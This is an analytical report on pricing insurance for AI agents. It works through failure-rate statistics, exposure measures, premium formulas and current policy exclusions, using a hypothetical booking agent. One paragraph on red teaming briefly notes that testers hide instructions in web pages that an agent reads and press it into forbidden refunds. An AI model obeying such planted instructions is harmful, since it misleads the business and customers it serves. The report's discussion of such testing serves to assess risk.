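To insure the travel company's booking agent, an insurer has to estimate how often the agent fails, how much a failure costs, and how much the company uses the agent. The equivalents in credit insurance are the probability that a buyer defaults, the share of the debt that creditors lose, and the value of the unpaid invoices.

### Incidents with no denominator

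Coface can calculate how often companies with a score of 5 default because it knows how many companies had that score and how many of them defaulted. Public records of AI failures give only the number of failures. The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports and public submissions, has numbered at least 1,697 incidents, but nobody knows how many times people used the same systems without trouble.

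Suppose the database contained 50 cases of customer service agents giving false information. If such agents had held 5 million conversations, the failure rate would be one in 100,000. With 5 billion conversations, it would be one in 100 million, and a fair premium per conversation would be a thousand times lower.

The entries also cover very different kinds of incidents. In one, a California police officer reportedly used a license-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The system presumably worked as designed, so the case doesn't help estimate how often a booking agent goes wrong.

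Growth figures also don't account for how much AI is used. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re's finding that American lawsuits over generative AI grew 978 percent from 2021 to 2025. But hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, so the risk per use could have fallen substantially. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) reports the broker WTW's finding that AI incidents rose about 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, again with no measure of use.

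Even counts of AI lawsuits differ by source. Trout and colleagues searched George Washington University's Database of AI Litigation for cases involving generative AI and similar systems, and found 217. They also cite another count, of about 800 AI suits by American consumers in 2025 alone.

### Why deployers barely appear in the data

The most useful breakdown of these records is in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 report by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson at the think tank RAND. It covers 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. Misinformation or deepfakes made up 599 of the incidents (84 percent), and 150 of the lawsuits (60 percent) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models, according to Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright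 suits are writing AI's first loss history*, told insurance brokers that their clients who deploy AI "barely register in the data yet".

Few cases in either category involve deployers. The person who makes a deepfake of a politician is unlikely to hold a business insurance policy, and an author whose book went into a training set sues the company that trained the model. Excluding both categories leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits. Even if all of them involved deployers, an insurer would have to divide them among every industry and every kind of system. By contrast, the Asian credit insurer that Yoo and colleagues studied had 55,389 trading connections to learn from in a single year.

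Deployers' losses are also easy to miss. If the booking agent deletes the travel company's records, the company restores them and has no reason to tell a journalist. If the agent misquotes a refund, the company probably pays the customer, and nobody goes to court. Trout and colleagues note that businesses keep such failures quiet to protect their reputations, so the true number is unknown.

Some of the missing losses are appearing in insurers' own records. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that underwriters of lawyers' professional liability insurance are seeing rising losses as law firms adopt AI. A credit insurer requires its policyholders to report every seriously overdue invoice, including those that never lead to a claim. An AI insurer could require deployers to report failures in the same way, but a deployer may never notice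 that its agent gave a wrong answer, whereas a seller can check its bank account to see whether a buyer has paid.

### Are failures becoming rarer?

Trout and colleagues tried to supply the missing denominator by building an index of AI usage alongside one of incidents, with both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and what OpenAI and Anthropic each disclose about misuse, such as banned accounts. The usage index averages the numbers of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and businesses' spending on access to models, which gets double weight.

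| | 2023 | 2025 | Average change a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 1 | 3.77 | +94% |
| Usage index | 1 | 19.26 | +339% |
| Incidents per unit of usage | 1 | 0.196 | −56% |

Trout and colleagues round the annual growth rates to 100 percent for incidents and 350 percent for usage. At those rates, incidents double each year and usage multiplies by 4.5, so after two years incidents are at about 4 times and usage at about 20 times their starting levels. Dividing the unrounded multiples, 3.77 by 19.26, gives 0.196, a fall of about 80 percent in incidents per use.

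When each data series was left out in turn, the ratio ended between 11 and 31 percent of its 2023 level. When two series were left out at a time, it fell in 35 of 36 versions. The exception relied on company disclosures with very little data for 2023.

These checks would catch one odd series, but not a bias that affects several. Trout and colleagues suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported as AI becomes routine. Suppose the incident index captured half of all incidents in 2023 and only a tenth in 2025. True incidents would have risen almost 19 times, about as fast as usage, so the apparent improvement would disappear. The companies' disclosures are probably biased in the other direction, since a company that looks harder for misuse finds more of it, and many of the accounts it bans never harmed anyone.

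The only comparison within one company is much less encouraging. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily messages to ChatGPT grew by a factor of 5.8. Actions and reports per message therefore fell by 12.5 percent, while the index fell by an average of 56 percent a year. Better detection may account for some of the difference.

The ratio can also fall because people start using AI for safer things. If a company adds 9 million harmless web searches to 1 million medical conversations, its incidents per use drop by 90 percent, even though the medical conversations are no safer.

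Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They have only three yearly figures, their incident index mixes actual harms with attempts and allegations, and most of their usage data describe consumers, whereas insurers mainly want to know about businesses. They claim only that usage is rising much faster than incidents, which seems right. But an insurer needs to know the failure rate as well as its trend, because an 80 percent fall could be from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000 or from one in a million to one in 5 million.

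### Testing the system directly

An insurer with no useful claims history can have someone test the agent repeatedly to see how often it fails. This is an advantage over trade credit, where an insurer cannot rerun a hotel chain's year 2,000 times to see how often it goes bankrupt.

A performance evaluation measures how often a particular system fails under the conditions it will meet in use. Testers might hold 2,000 realistic conversations with the booking agent about cancellations, refunds and lost luggage, and count the wrong answers. A benchmark, by contrast, is a standard set of questions for comparing models. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for a first sorting but less useful for pricing insurance for a particular deployment.

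In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail. They might press the agent for a refund the rules forbid, or hide an instruction in a hotel's web page that the agent will read. They also need to persist, because an agent that refuses a request at first may give in by the tenth message. Red teaming helps an insurer judge how bad a failure could be, but by itself it doesn't show how often the system will fail in use. If testers extract a forbidden refund in 30 of 100 attempts, the insurer still doesn't know how many customers will try, or how good they will be at it.

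### What a perfect test result proves

Suppose the booking agent gets through all 2,000 test conversations without a mistake. If its chance of failing in each conversation is *p*, and the conversations are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result. That rate is very close to 3 divided by *n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 2,000 conversations, it is 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15 percent. An agent with a higher failure rate would have made at least one mistake in the test more than 95 percent of the time.

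Coface assigns the same 0.15 percent risk to a score of 8, two grades from the top of its scale. But a hotel chain with that score faces the risk once a year, while the agent faces it in every conversation. If the travel company's agent handles 500,000 conversations a year, the test cannot rule out 750 failures a year.

| Test conversations, no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
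|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 15,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 750 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 15 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.5 |

The true rate may be far below the upper bound. If it were one in a million, an insurer that priced for 750 failures would overcharge by a factor of 1,500. The insurer can't distinguish that rate from the upper bound without a much larger test. Checking 3 million conversations at one minute each would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

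Testers can use another AI model to check the conversations, but it will make mistakes too. If it misses half of all failures, finding none in 2,000 conversations gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the failure rate instead of 0.15 percent. A single real failure raises the bound from 0.15 to about 0.24 percent.

### Why the real failure rate may be higher

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and test conversations often aren't independent. Testers may write 100 situations and run each one 20 times. If the agent always responds to the same situation in the same way, the 2,000 runs count as only 100 trials, and the bound is 3 percent.

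Real customers may also behave differently from the testers. Suppose 1 percent of real conversations take place during airline strikes, which the test left out, and the agent gets 20 percent of those wrong. Those conversations alone would produce an overall failure rate of 0.2 percent, which is above the bound from the perfect test. Credit insurers' grades had the same weakness when the pandemic began.

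A deployer that wants cheaper insurance can correct the mistakes it finds in a test, run the same test again and report a perfect score, even though the agent still makes similar mistakes elsewhere. The insurer or an independent tester therefore has to keep some of the test questions secret.

When the model provider releases a new version or the travel company rewrites the agent's instructions, the 2,000 conversations are, strictly speaking, evidence about an agent that no longer exists. Most of the new version's behavior will probably be the same, so the old result keeps some value, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how much. Trout and colleagues recommend regular testing, and some standards already require it every quarter. If each quarter's 2,000 conversations counted only for the version tested, the bound would stay at 0.15 percent. Even if the agent never changed and the results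 could be added together, it would take 375 years to reach 3 million conversations.

Credit insurers also work with old information, but they have graded companies through many years of good and bad trading, and borrowing too much is roughly as dangerous for a company now as it was in 1990. AI agents have no such long record.

### Right once or right every time

One correct answer proves less when a model is inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tested the consistency of 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

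The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Each solved every group of questions on at least one try, so the failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

The gap was far wider for some weaker models. Among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, success on at least one of several tries ranged from 98.5 to 100 percent, while the consistent score ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent. An insurer that looked only at the first measure would have rated all 12 about the same.

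Single-try accuracy is the figure to use for estimating the number of failures in a year, because each customer normally asks once. Consistency matters for designing the test. An inconsistent agent may explain the refund rules correctly on Monday and get them wrong on Tuesday, so testers have to ask it the same thing many times and in different words. Small error rates also compound over tasks with several steps. An agent with a 97 percent chance of success at each of ten independent steps would complete the whole task only about 74 percent of the time.

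An insurer shouldn't use these error rates directly, though. Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five models had failed, so the exam is harder for AI than ordinary work of the same apparent difficulty. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, which is much more worrying for an agent that reads photographs of damaged luggage than for one that only handles text. Each question also needed only one reply, without the tools or long conversations that cause many of an agent's problems.

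Such tests cannot measure the risk of some losses. RAND's list of root causes includes model error and security vulnerabilities, which testers can look for, but also bad governance, such as executives exaggerating what their company's AI can do. Investors who sue over such claims may have no complaint about the system's answers.

### How much does a failure cost?

In trade credit, the invoices and the credit limit cap the loss in advance, and the uncertain part is how much creditors will recover. Published AI losses range from Air Canada's 812 Canadian dollars to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, roughly 2.5 million times as much.

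But these amounts don't belong on the same scale:

| Case | Amount | Did an AI system in use cause the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's refund policy | 812 Canadian dollars, awarded | Yes, at a deployer |
| Wolf River Electric's suit against Google | Tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts | Allegedly, with Google as both provider and deployer |
| Wrongful death suits over chatbots | Possibly millions or tens of millions each | Allegedly, with providers such as OpenAI and Google as defendants |
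| Anthropic's settlement with authors | $1.5 billion | No, the dispute was over pirated books used in training |

Trout and colleagues estimated the figure for the wrongful death suits. Anthropic's settlement would have been just as large if no business had ever used its model, so an insurer can't use it to estimate the travel company's likely losses. Without that settlement, the figures range from hundreds of dollars to tens of millions. Only the smallest is a court award against an ordinary deployer. The others are claimed or estimated liabilities of some of the world's richest companies, which attract larger demands than a travel company would.

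The top of this range will probably rise. Trout and colleagues report that AI systems' abilities are improving faster than their reliability, and businesses are likely to give more capable agents more important work. An agent that fails less often can still cause larger losses when it fails.

Large, rare losses also make the average loss hard to estimate. Suppose that out of 1,000 failures, 999 cost €1,000 each and one costs €10 million. The average is about €11,000, but an insurer that has seen only 100 of them has a 90 percent chance of having missed the expensive one, and in that case it would put the average at €1,000. In trade credit, the insurer can at least see which buyers owe the large amounts.

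Public incident databases rarely record costs, so Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use the costs of similar mistakes by people. A company faces much the same claim whether an employee or an AI agent gives bad financial advice or leaks a customer's data, and insurers have decades of records of claims over employees' mistakes. This approach is sensible for a single mistake, but an agent can repeat its mistake to every customer who asks before anyone notices. If Air Canada's chatbot had given the same wrong answer to 10,000 customers and each had lost the same amount, the bill would have been 8.1 million Canadian dollars.

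If one AI failure causes 10,000 small losses, an insurer could record them separately or as one large loss. The first method gives a high frequency and a low severity, and the second gives the reverse. An insurer that combined the frequency from one method with the severity from the other would misestimate total losses by a factor of 10,000. Trade credit insurers rarely have this problem, because they can add up everything one buyer owes and treat its bankruptcy as a single event.

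### What should an insurer count as exposure?

Insurers of AI usually measure exposure by the policyholder's revenue or size, which they already collect for other policies. Another indicator is whether the business uses AI at all, and Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) starts from data on which businesses do. But this indicator doesn't distinguish a business that uses AI to summarize a few internal documents from one that lets AI agents deal with all its customers.

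Suppose the travel company tests its booking agent on 10,000 conversations in the first year, then puts it on every page of its website, where it handles 500,000 in the second. Its revenue rises from €20 million to €21 million, and its number of customers also grows by 5 percent. Exposure has then grown 50-fold if measured by conversations, but only 5 percent if measured by revenue or customers. Even if the agent's failure rate falls by 80 percent, from one in 1,000 conversations to one in 5,000, expected failures rise from 10 to 100. Anecdotal data from partners of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company suggest that usage typically jumps in this way when a company moves from a trial to full use.

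| Measure | What it has going for it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Accountants check it, and insurers already ask for it | How much of the business the AI system handles |
| Number of users | Easy to count and closer to the activity | One user may ask a single question, another may run an agent all day |
| Number of actions | Rises and falls with the chances to fail | An action may be a one-line answer or a €20,000 booking |

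Counting actions is the best of the three, but the insurer has to choose the unit carefully. AI companies often measure use in tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, can use many times more tokens for the same reply. A travel company that switched to one would appear to have multiplied its exposure while serving the same customers. Spending understates growth in exposure, because the price of a given level of performance keeps falling and a company can do more each year for the same money. Completed conversations, bookings and refunds are safer units because they mean the same thing after a change of model.

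Where the agent handles money, the insurer can go further and measure exposure in euros. If the agent pays out 100,000 refunds a year at an average of €50, it handles €5 million. If the travel company checks the refunds every week and can stop the agent at once, the most that the agent can wrongly pay out before someone notices is about a week's worth:

€5 million × 7/365 ≈ €96,000

This is the same correction as counting the furniture maker's unpaid invoices instead of its yearly sales. It assumes the agent pays refunds at its normal rate, so the company also needs to limit how much the agent can pay out in a week. With that limit, this part of the risk looks much like trade credit.

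No similar sum exists for what the agent says, such as its false claim about bedbugs. The insurer can count each statement as an action and use past cases to guess the average cost, but it can't tell from the travel company's records which statements are dangerous.

The deployer can declare its agent's actions to the insurer as the furniture maker declares its sales, and the insurer could check the count against the model provider's usage data. But even an accurate count covers only the current year's activity. The furniture maker's exposure to a sale ends when the hotel chain pays its invoice, while a deployer whose agent gives a customer bad advice remains exposed until the customer can no longer sue, which may be years later.

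## Can an AI premium be calculated like a credit premium?

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing insurance on AI agents, which they call schematic:

**premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

Multiplying severity, probability and exposure gives the expected loss, as it does in trade credit. The system factor adjusts the price for the agent's design and safeguards, and the sector factor adjusts it for the industry the agent works in. The accumulation factor accounts for the risk of one event causing losses for many policyholders at once.

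| AI premium | Credit premium |
|---|---|
| Exposure: the number of actions the agent takes | The unpaid invoices, in money |
| Probability: the chance of a harmful failure per action | The chance that a buyer defaults within a year |
| Severity: the cost of one failure | The share of the debt that creditors fail to recover |
| System factor | The seller's past losses and credit procedures |
| Sector factor | Partly in the buyer's grade |
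| Accumulation factor | No separate factor, part of the charge for capital |
| No equivalent | The insured percentage |
| 1 − profit margin | The target loss ratio |

Severity is the part of the credit premium calculation that fits AI least well, because a trade credit loss is a percentage of a known debt, while a loss from AI has no upper limit.

The system factor can also lead an insurer to count the same safeguard twice. If a filter halves an agent's failures and the agent was tested with the filter on, the measured probability already includes the benefit. A further discount for the filter would make the premium too low. The factor makes sense only for safeguards that the test couldn't capture, such as a good plan for shutting the agent down.

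A bigger gap is in the denominator, which has a profit margin but no separate term for running costs or the cost of capital. With a profit margin of 10 percent, the formula would have given the American furniture maker a premium of $26,300 instead of $47,300. Running costs at Atradius' rate would take $9,400 of that, leaving $16,900 to pay expected claims of $23,700. So the insurer has to include running costs and the cost of capital in the "profit margin" or add them separately. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of businesses adopting AI, adds separate charges for expenses and for losses under stress. The formula also has no term for the insurer's uncertainty about the inputs, which for AI may matter more than any of the terms it does have.

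### One agent, three prices

Suppose an American travel company insures an agent that takes 1,000,000 actions a year, such as answering a question or changing a booking. The agent has passed 2,000 tests without a harmful failure, and a failure would cost $200. With all three adjustment factors set to 1, the expected loss depends on how the insurer reads the test:

| Reading of the test | Failure rate | Failures a year | Expected loss |
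|---|---|---|---|
| The observed rate | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| The average under a uniform prior | 1 in 2,002 | 500 | $100,000 |
| The 95 percent upper bound | 3 in 2,000 | 1,500 | $300,000 |

The observed rate is too low. An agent that fails once in 10,000 actions would pass all 2,000 tests about 82 percent of the time, and then fail 100 times a year. The upper bound from the rule of three is the highest failure rate that is plausible given the test results. An insurer that based its premiums on this bound would rarely lose money, but it would overcharge most of its customers.

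A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before the test. The insurer then weights each rate by how well it fits the result and takes the average. After *n* tests without a failure, the average is

1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

Treating all failure rates as equally likely is not a neutral compromise, because it means expecting a new agent to fail in half its actions, and no company would deploy an agent like that. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 percent and gives an expected loss of about $50,000 from the same test.

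Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have adjusted premiums by up to about 40 percent based on safety reports. If the system factor for AI has a similar effect, it changes the premium less than the choice of prior does.

### A rare loss of $10 million

Now suppose the agent could also fail in a way that costs $10 million, for instance by exposing every customer's passport details. The insurer has to assume how likely this is:

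| Assumed chance in a year | Expected loss from the rare failure | Total, with $100,000 for small failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |

The tests hardly help the insurer choose a row. They rule out only failure rates above 0.15 percent per action, and at that rate the agent would cause 1,500 of these disasters a year, costing $15 billion. To show that the chance of a disaster is at most 1 in 100 a year, the agent would have to pass 300 million tests, as many as the actions it performs in 300 years.

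Changing the system would be easier. If the travel company stores the passport details where the agent can't reach them, the insurer no longer needs to guess how often the agent would leak them.

### What does uncertainty cost?

If the insurer knew that the agent fails 500 times per million actions, a year's small claims would seldom differ from their expected total by more than $9,000. But the insurer doesn't know the rate, and under the uniform prior there is a 37 percent chance that the true expected loss is above $100,000 and a 5 percent chance that it is above $300,000.

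How much extra the insurer should charge for uncertainty about an agent's risk depends on its other policies. If it covers 1,000 agents, its errors will largely cancel out if it has misjudged each one for a different reason, but not if its testers overlooked the same weakness in all of them. A high charge for uncertainty also makes adverse selection more likely.

The insurer has a second cost because it must keep enough money available to pay the $10 million loss. Suppose it covers 100 companies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of the loss each year. It expects one loss a year and collects $10 million to pay for it. The chance of four or more losses in a year is just under 2 percent, so the insurer needs $30 million to be able to pay in 98 years out of 100. Shareholders must provide $20 million of that. If they want an extra return of 10 percent a year for the risk, that costs $2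 million a year, or $20,000 per policyholder.

An insurer with only one such policyholder would need nearly $10 million of capital. That capital would cost almost $1 million a year, to cover an expected loss of $100,000. Pooling makes the cover affordable, as long as the policyholders don't all suffer losses at the same time. Trout and colleagues warn that pooling can fail even when losses don't share a cause. If a loss on one policy can be far larger than the losses on all the others, each new policy may increase the insurer's risk of ruin by more than its premium makes up for.

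### Weighing one company's record against everyone else's

The furniture maker's insurer could blend the seller's own claims record with an estimate from its buyers' grades. An insurer of AI could likewise blend the travel company's record with the experience of similar policyholders, a method that actuaries call credibility weighting. Mahler (1990), in *An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters*, gives the usual form:

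**new estimate = own record × credibility + prior estimate × (1 − credibility)**

Credibility is a weight between 0 and 1. A common formula for it is *n* ÷ (*n* + *K*), where *n* is the amount of experience. *K* is larger when results depend more on luck and less on real differences between policyholders.

Suppose other companies' booking agents fail once in 20,000 actions on average, which would cost the travel company $10,000 a year, and suppose *K* is also 20,000. The 2,000 tests then have a credibility of 2,000 ÷ 22,000, or 9 percent. Since the travel company's own record is zero failures, the new estimate is

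$0 × 9% + $10,000 × 91% ≈ $9,100

This is about an eleventh of the figure from the uniform prior. Using the uniform prior is the same as credibility weighting with a *K* of 2 and an imaginary class of agents that fail half the time. Knowing how comparable agents have performed therefore helps the insurer far more than another few thousand tests.

After the launch, the agent's own record grows quickly, as long as the company notices the agent's failures. Within a week the agent has taken about 19,000 actions, and its record counts for half of the estimate. Within a year it counts for 98 percent. But for the $10 million failure, if the class average is one in 100 million actions and *K* is 100 million, a full year's record counts for only 1 percent.

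*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) calculates such weights for an AI system already in wide use, the driverless taxis of the American company Waymo. The data cover 648 crashes over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities, from June 2025 to April 2026.

| City | Miles (millions) | Own crashes per million miles | Credibility | Blended rate |
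|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Even Phoenix's record of nearly 47 million miles gets less than half the weight. For a hypothetical launch in Miami, with no local record, Jang's fuller model gives a 95 percent range of 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. A premium based on the top of that range would be about 250 times as high as one based on the bottom.

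Pricing real policies would be harder still. Jang counts every reported crash, regardless of fault, and liability claims are roughly a tenth as frequent as those crashes. The study also leaves out severity, although Waymo's insurer could at least estimate it from a century of claims against human drivers.

### How model changes shorten the record

A record is useful only if it describes the system the insurer is covering now. Jang treats each Waymo software release as a sudden change in the risk, whereas human drivers as a group change slowly. But about 99 percent of the records carry the same version label, so the public data can't show how much a new release changes the risk.

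Suppose the travel company's provider replaces the model every three months, and the insurer counts only the current version's record. By the end of each quarter, the agent has taken 250,000 actions, which gives its record a weight of 93 percent for small failures but only 0.25 percent for the $10 million failure. Both weights return to zero when the provider replaces the model. Frequent changes therefore do little harm to the pricing of small failures, but they prevent the insurer from learning about large ones from the company's own record. The class average also becomes outdated, because other companies' agents are running on new models too.

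Discarding the whole record at each change is probably too strict. Mahler illustrates a gentler approach with the results of 16 American baseball teams from 1901 to 1960. The correlation between a team's results in two seasons was about 0.64 when the seasons were one year apart, about 0.29 when they were five years apart, and hardly distinguishable from chance at ten. Mahler concludes that when risks shift like this, older years deserve much less weight, and adding more of them may barely improve the estimate.

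An insurer of AI would need to know how quickly its data becomes less useful. Nobody has decades of data on agents from which to estimate this, and a new model may change some kinds of failure a lot and others not at all. Zhu suggests requiring policyholders to report changes that materially increase the risk, such as giving the agent more authority, but not every routine update. These reports would also help the insurer judge when old data is no longer relevant.

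### Pricing one task at a time

An insurer could look at what an agent does in each task instead of estimating its average failure rate. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) prices a single task from the customer, the type of work, and the trace, or log of the agent's actions.

Their program sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It then scores the action for how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when in the task it happens, and how clearly the log would prove that the agent caused the harm. It multiplies the other scores by the irreversibility score, which is 0 for reading a file, 0.8 for sending an email, 0.9 for completing a payment and 1 for permanent deletion.

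The program combines the average score with the worst scores, so that one dangerous step can't disappear among many harmless ones, and converts the result into a probability of failure. Fixed rules then turn this into an expected claim, allowing for the customer's assets, the deductible, the policy limit and the share that the policyholder bears. The premium is

**premium = 1.05 × expected loss + 0.3 × average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases + $50**

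This adds two of the items missing from Trout and colleagues' formula, because the $50 covers administration and the middle term covers capital.

In one example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then changes a live database. Eight of its ten steps alter nothing. When it reaches the database change, the estimated chance of failure jumps from 6 to 23 percent, and it ends at 22 percent. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324. A company would be unlikely to pay that for one task when Xu and colleagues put the cost of a short engineer review at $80. In their scheme, the jump would trigger such a review before the agent changed the database, so the log is more useful here for preventing the loss than for pricing it.

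The researchers tested the method on 25,000 invented tasks. A flat price missed the correct expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while the trace-based price missed it by $569. The flat price overcharged customers with little at stake by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged financial businesses by up to $55,000. In the researchers' simulated market, the overcharged customers left and the flat price rose, as expected under adverse selection.

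These results are less impressive than they look. The researchers generated each invented trace from a hidden probability of failure, which the pricing method then had to recover from the trace. They set the correct loss by multiplying the same probability by an assumed severity, so the test can't show whether the severities are realistic. The risk scores put the invented tasks almost in the right order but did much worse on 5,000 real coding tasks. When a real task that failed was compared with one that succeeded, the failed task was scored as riskier about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

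Xu and colleagues also applied the method to 1,000 real coding logs, again with assumed losses. They estimate that sending 18.8 percent of the tasks for review or similar checks would have cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent. An expert who checked 300 of the program's labels accepted 295 unchanged, which supports the rules but not the dollar amounts.

Even with this much detail, the insurer often ran out of money. In simulations without outside capital, premiums covered claims and costs only 23.8 percent of the time. Raising the charge for the worst cases from 0.3 to 1 increased that figure to 79.8 percent, but fewer customers bought cover.

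The same formula gives an odd result for the travel company's $10 million loss. If the chance is 1 in 100 a year, one in five of the worst 5 percent of years includes the loss, so the average for those years is $2 million. The premium for this loss alone is then

1.05 × $100,000 + 0.3 × $2,000,000 + $50 ≈ $705,000

If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the premium is about $70,500. The charge for the worst cases makes the premium about seven times the expected loss, but the premium still rises and falls with a probability that nobody has measured.

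### Where do the severities come from?

Zhu offers a pricing framework with no formula. It asks the insurer to gather five kinds of evidence:

- what the agent does, how often, and what it has permission to change
- how well approvals, logs, access limits and other controls work
- a library of loss scenarios, such as fraud by an agent or an outage at a provider
- the cost of comparable claims
- which policyholders depend on the same providers

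In this framework, permissions affect the price more than revenue does. Zhu also expects a steady flow of ordinary losses and occasional catastrophes, like the $200 and $10 million failures, and wants insurers to hold capital for both. The framework identifies sensible factors to examine but doesn't specify how much each should affect the price, so two insurers could follow it for the same travel company and quote prices ten times apart.

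Zhu's defense is that insurers can't wait for a full claims history, because by then poor contract terms and a poor mix of customers may already be established. Meanwhile, insurers should record the AI-specific cause of every claim, so that the history exists when they need it. If they file the passport leak only as a cyber claim, it won't help anyone price coverage for the next agent.

All three proposals base their estimates of loss severity on outside sources. Trout and colleagues start from the cost of human mistakes, and Zhu would use claims from cyber, media, professional and product liability insurance, plus the lawsuits over AI so far. Both approaches are therefore hard to apply to a mistake that an agent repeats thousands of times.

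Xu and colleagues assume a range of possible losses for each type of work. The average loss is $4,100 for documents, $24,300 for coding and $501,000 for finance. They compared the scale of these losses with 31 public cases, many of them ordinary data breaches and outages. They say their figures aren't final insurance rates.

The average loss depends heavily on losses that nobody has seen yet. In the financial range, half of all losses are below about $163,000. If the range were wider, with a spread parameter of 2 instead of 1.5, the midpoint would stay the same but the average would rise from $501,000 to $1.2 million. An insurer with a few dozen claims would have trouble telling the two ranges apart, but the wider one would justify a premium 2.4 times as high.

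### Which harms can an insurer price?

An insurer can price small, frequent failures that the deployer notices quickly, such as wrong refunds and botched bookings. It can count the actions, the cost of each failure is fairly predictable, and it can learn more from a few weeks of use than from any test. But the travel company has little reason to insure these failures. At a 50 percent loss ratio, it would pay $200,000 a year in premiums to receive about $100,000 in claims, when it could budget for the $100,000 itself. A deductible would leave these losses with the company.

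The company needs insurance for the $10 million loss, and the premium for that loss is mostly a matter of judgment. Trade credit insurers have an easier job because a default that is rare for one furniture maker is common among all the buyers they cover. An AI insurer could try to get the same advantage by pooling policyholders, but it would need to see about 36 large losses to estimate their frequency to within a third either way. If the true chance is 1 percent a year per policyholder, that takes 36 years with 100 policyholders and a little over four months with 10,000. The policyholders' agents would also have to be similar enough to compare, and few insurers will soon have 10,000 such policyholders.

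Until then, an insurer can limit its losses from misjudging the risk by capping what it pays. Suppose it assumes that a $10 million loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, when the true chance is 1 in 100. Without a cap, it undercharges by $90,000 a year before costs. With a limit of $1 million, it undercharges by $9,000. The travel company gets insurance at a tolerable price but bears the other $9 million of the loss.

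The method works worst for false statements such as the bedbug claim, which the insurer can't pick out in advance, and for agents without a fixed job. Xu and colleagues exclude agents that explore freely or set new goals, because such agents don't repeat comparable tasks often enough to build a record. They would insure such an agent only once it has a narrower job or a firm cap on losses.

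## What do insurers of AI demand and exclude today?

Most businesses with insurance against AI losses have never paid for it separately. Their older policies neither name AI nor exclude it, so their insurers may have to pay for a chatbot's mistake as they would for an employee's. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that it accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. George Lewin-Smith, founder of the AI insurance company Testudo, told S&P Global Market Intelligence that insurers are already paying such claims without really understanding the risk. He has a commercial interest in this view, because Testudo sells affirmative cover, the alternative that expressly names AI losses.

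Under silent cover, the travel company can't be sure that its insurer will pay. The insurer can't tell from its records how many policyholders run agents, so it can't charge them for the risk. Insurers can end this uncertainty by explicitly covering or excluding AI losses. Many of the largest American insurers have prepared to exclude them.

### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies. In January 2026 it introduced exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's summary of three:

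- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 applies to cover for a company's products and completed work, and removes bodily injury and property damage.

Even without the exclusions, general liability insurance normally wouldn't pay to restore the travel company's own deleted records or to compensate a customer who lost money because of a wrong answer about refunds, so the exclusions change little for those losses. They matter more for the hotel's lawsuit over the bedbug story.

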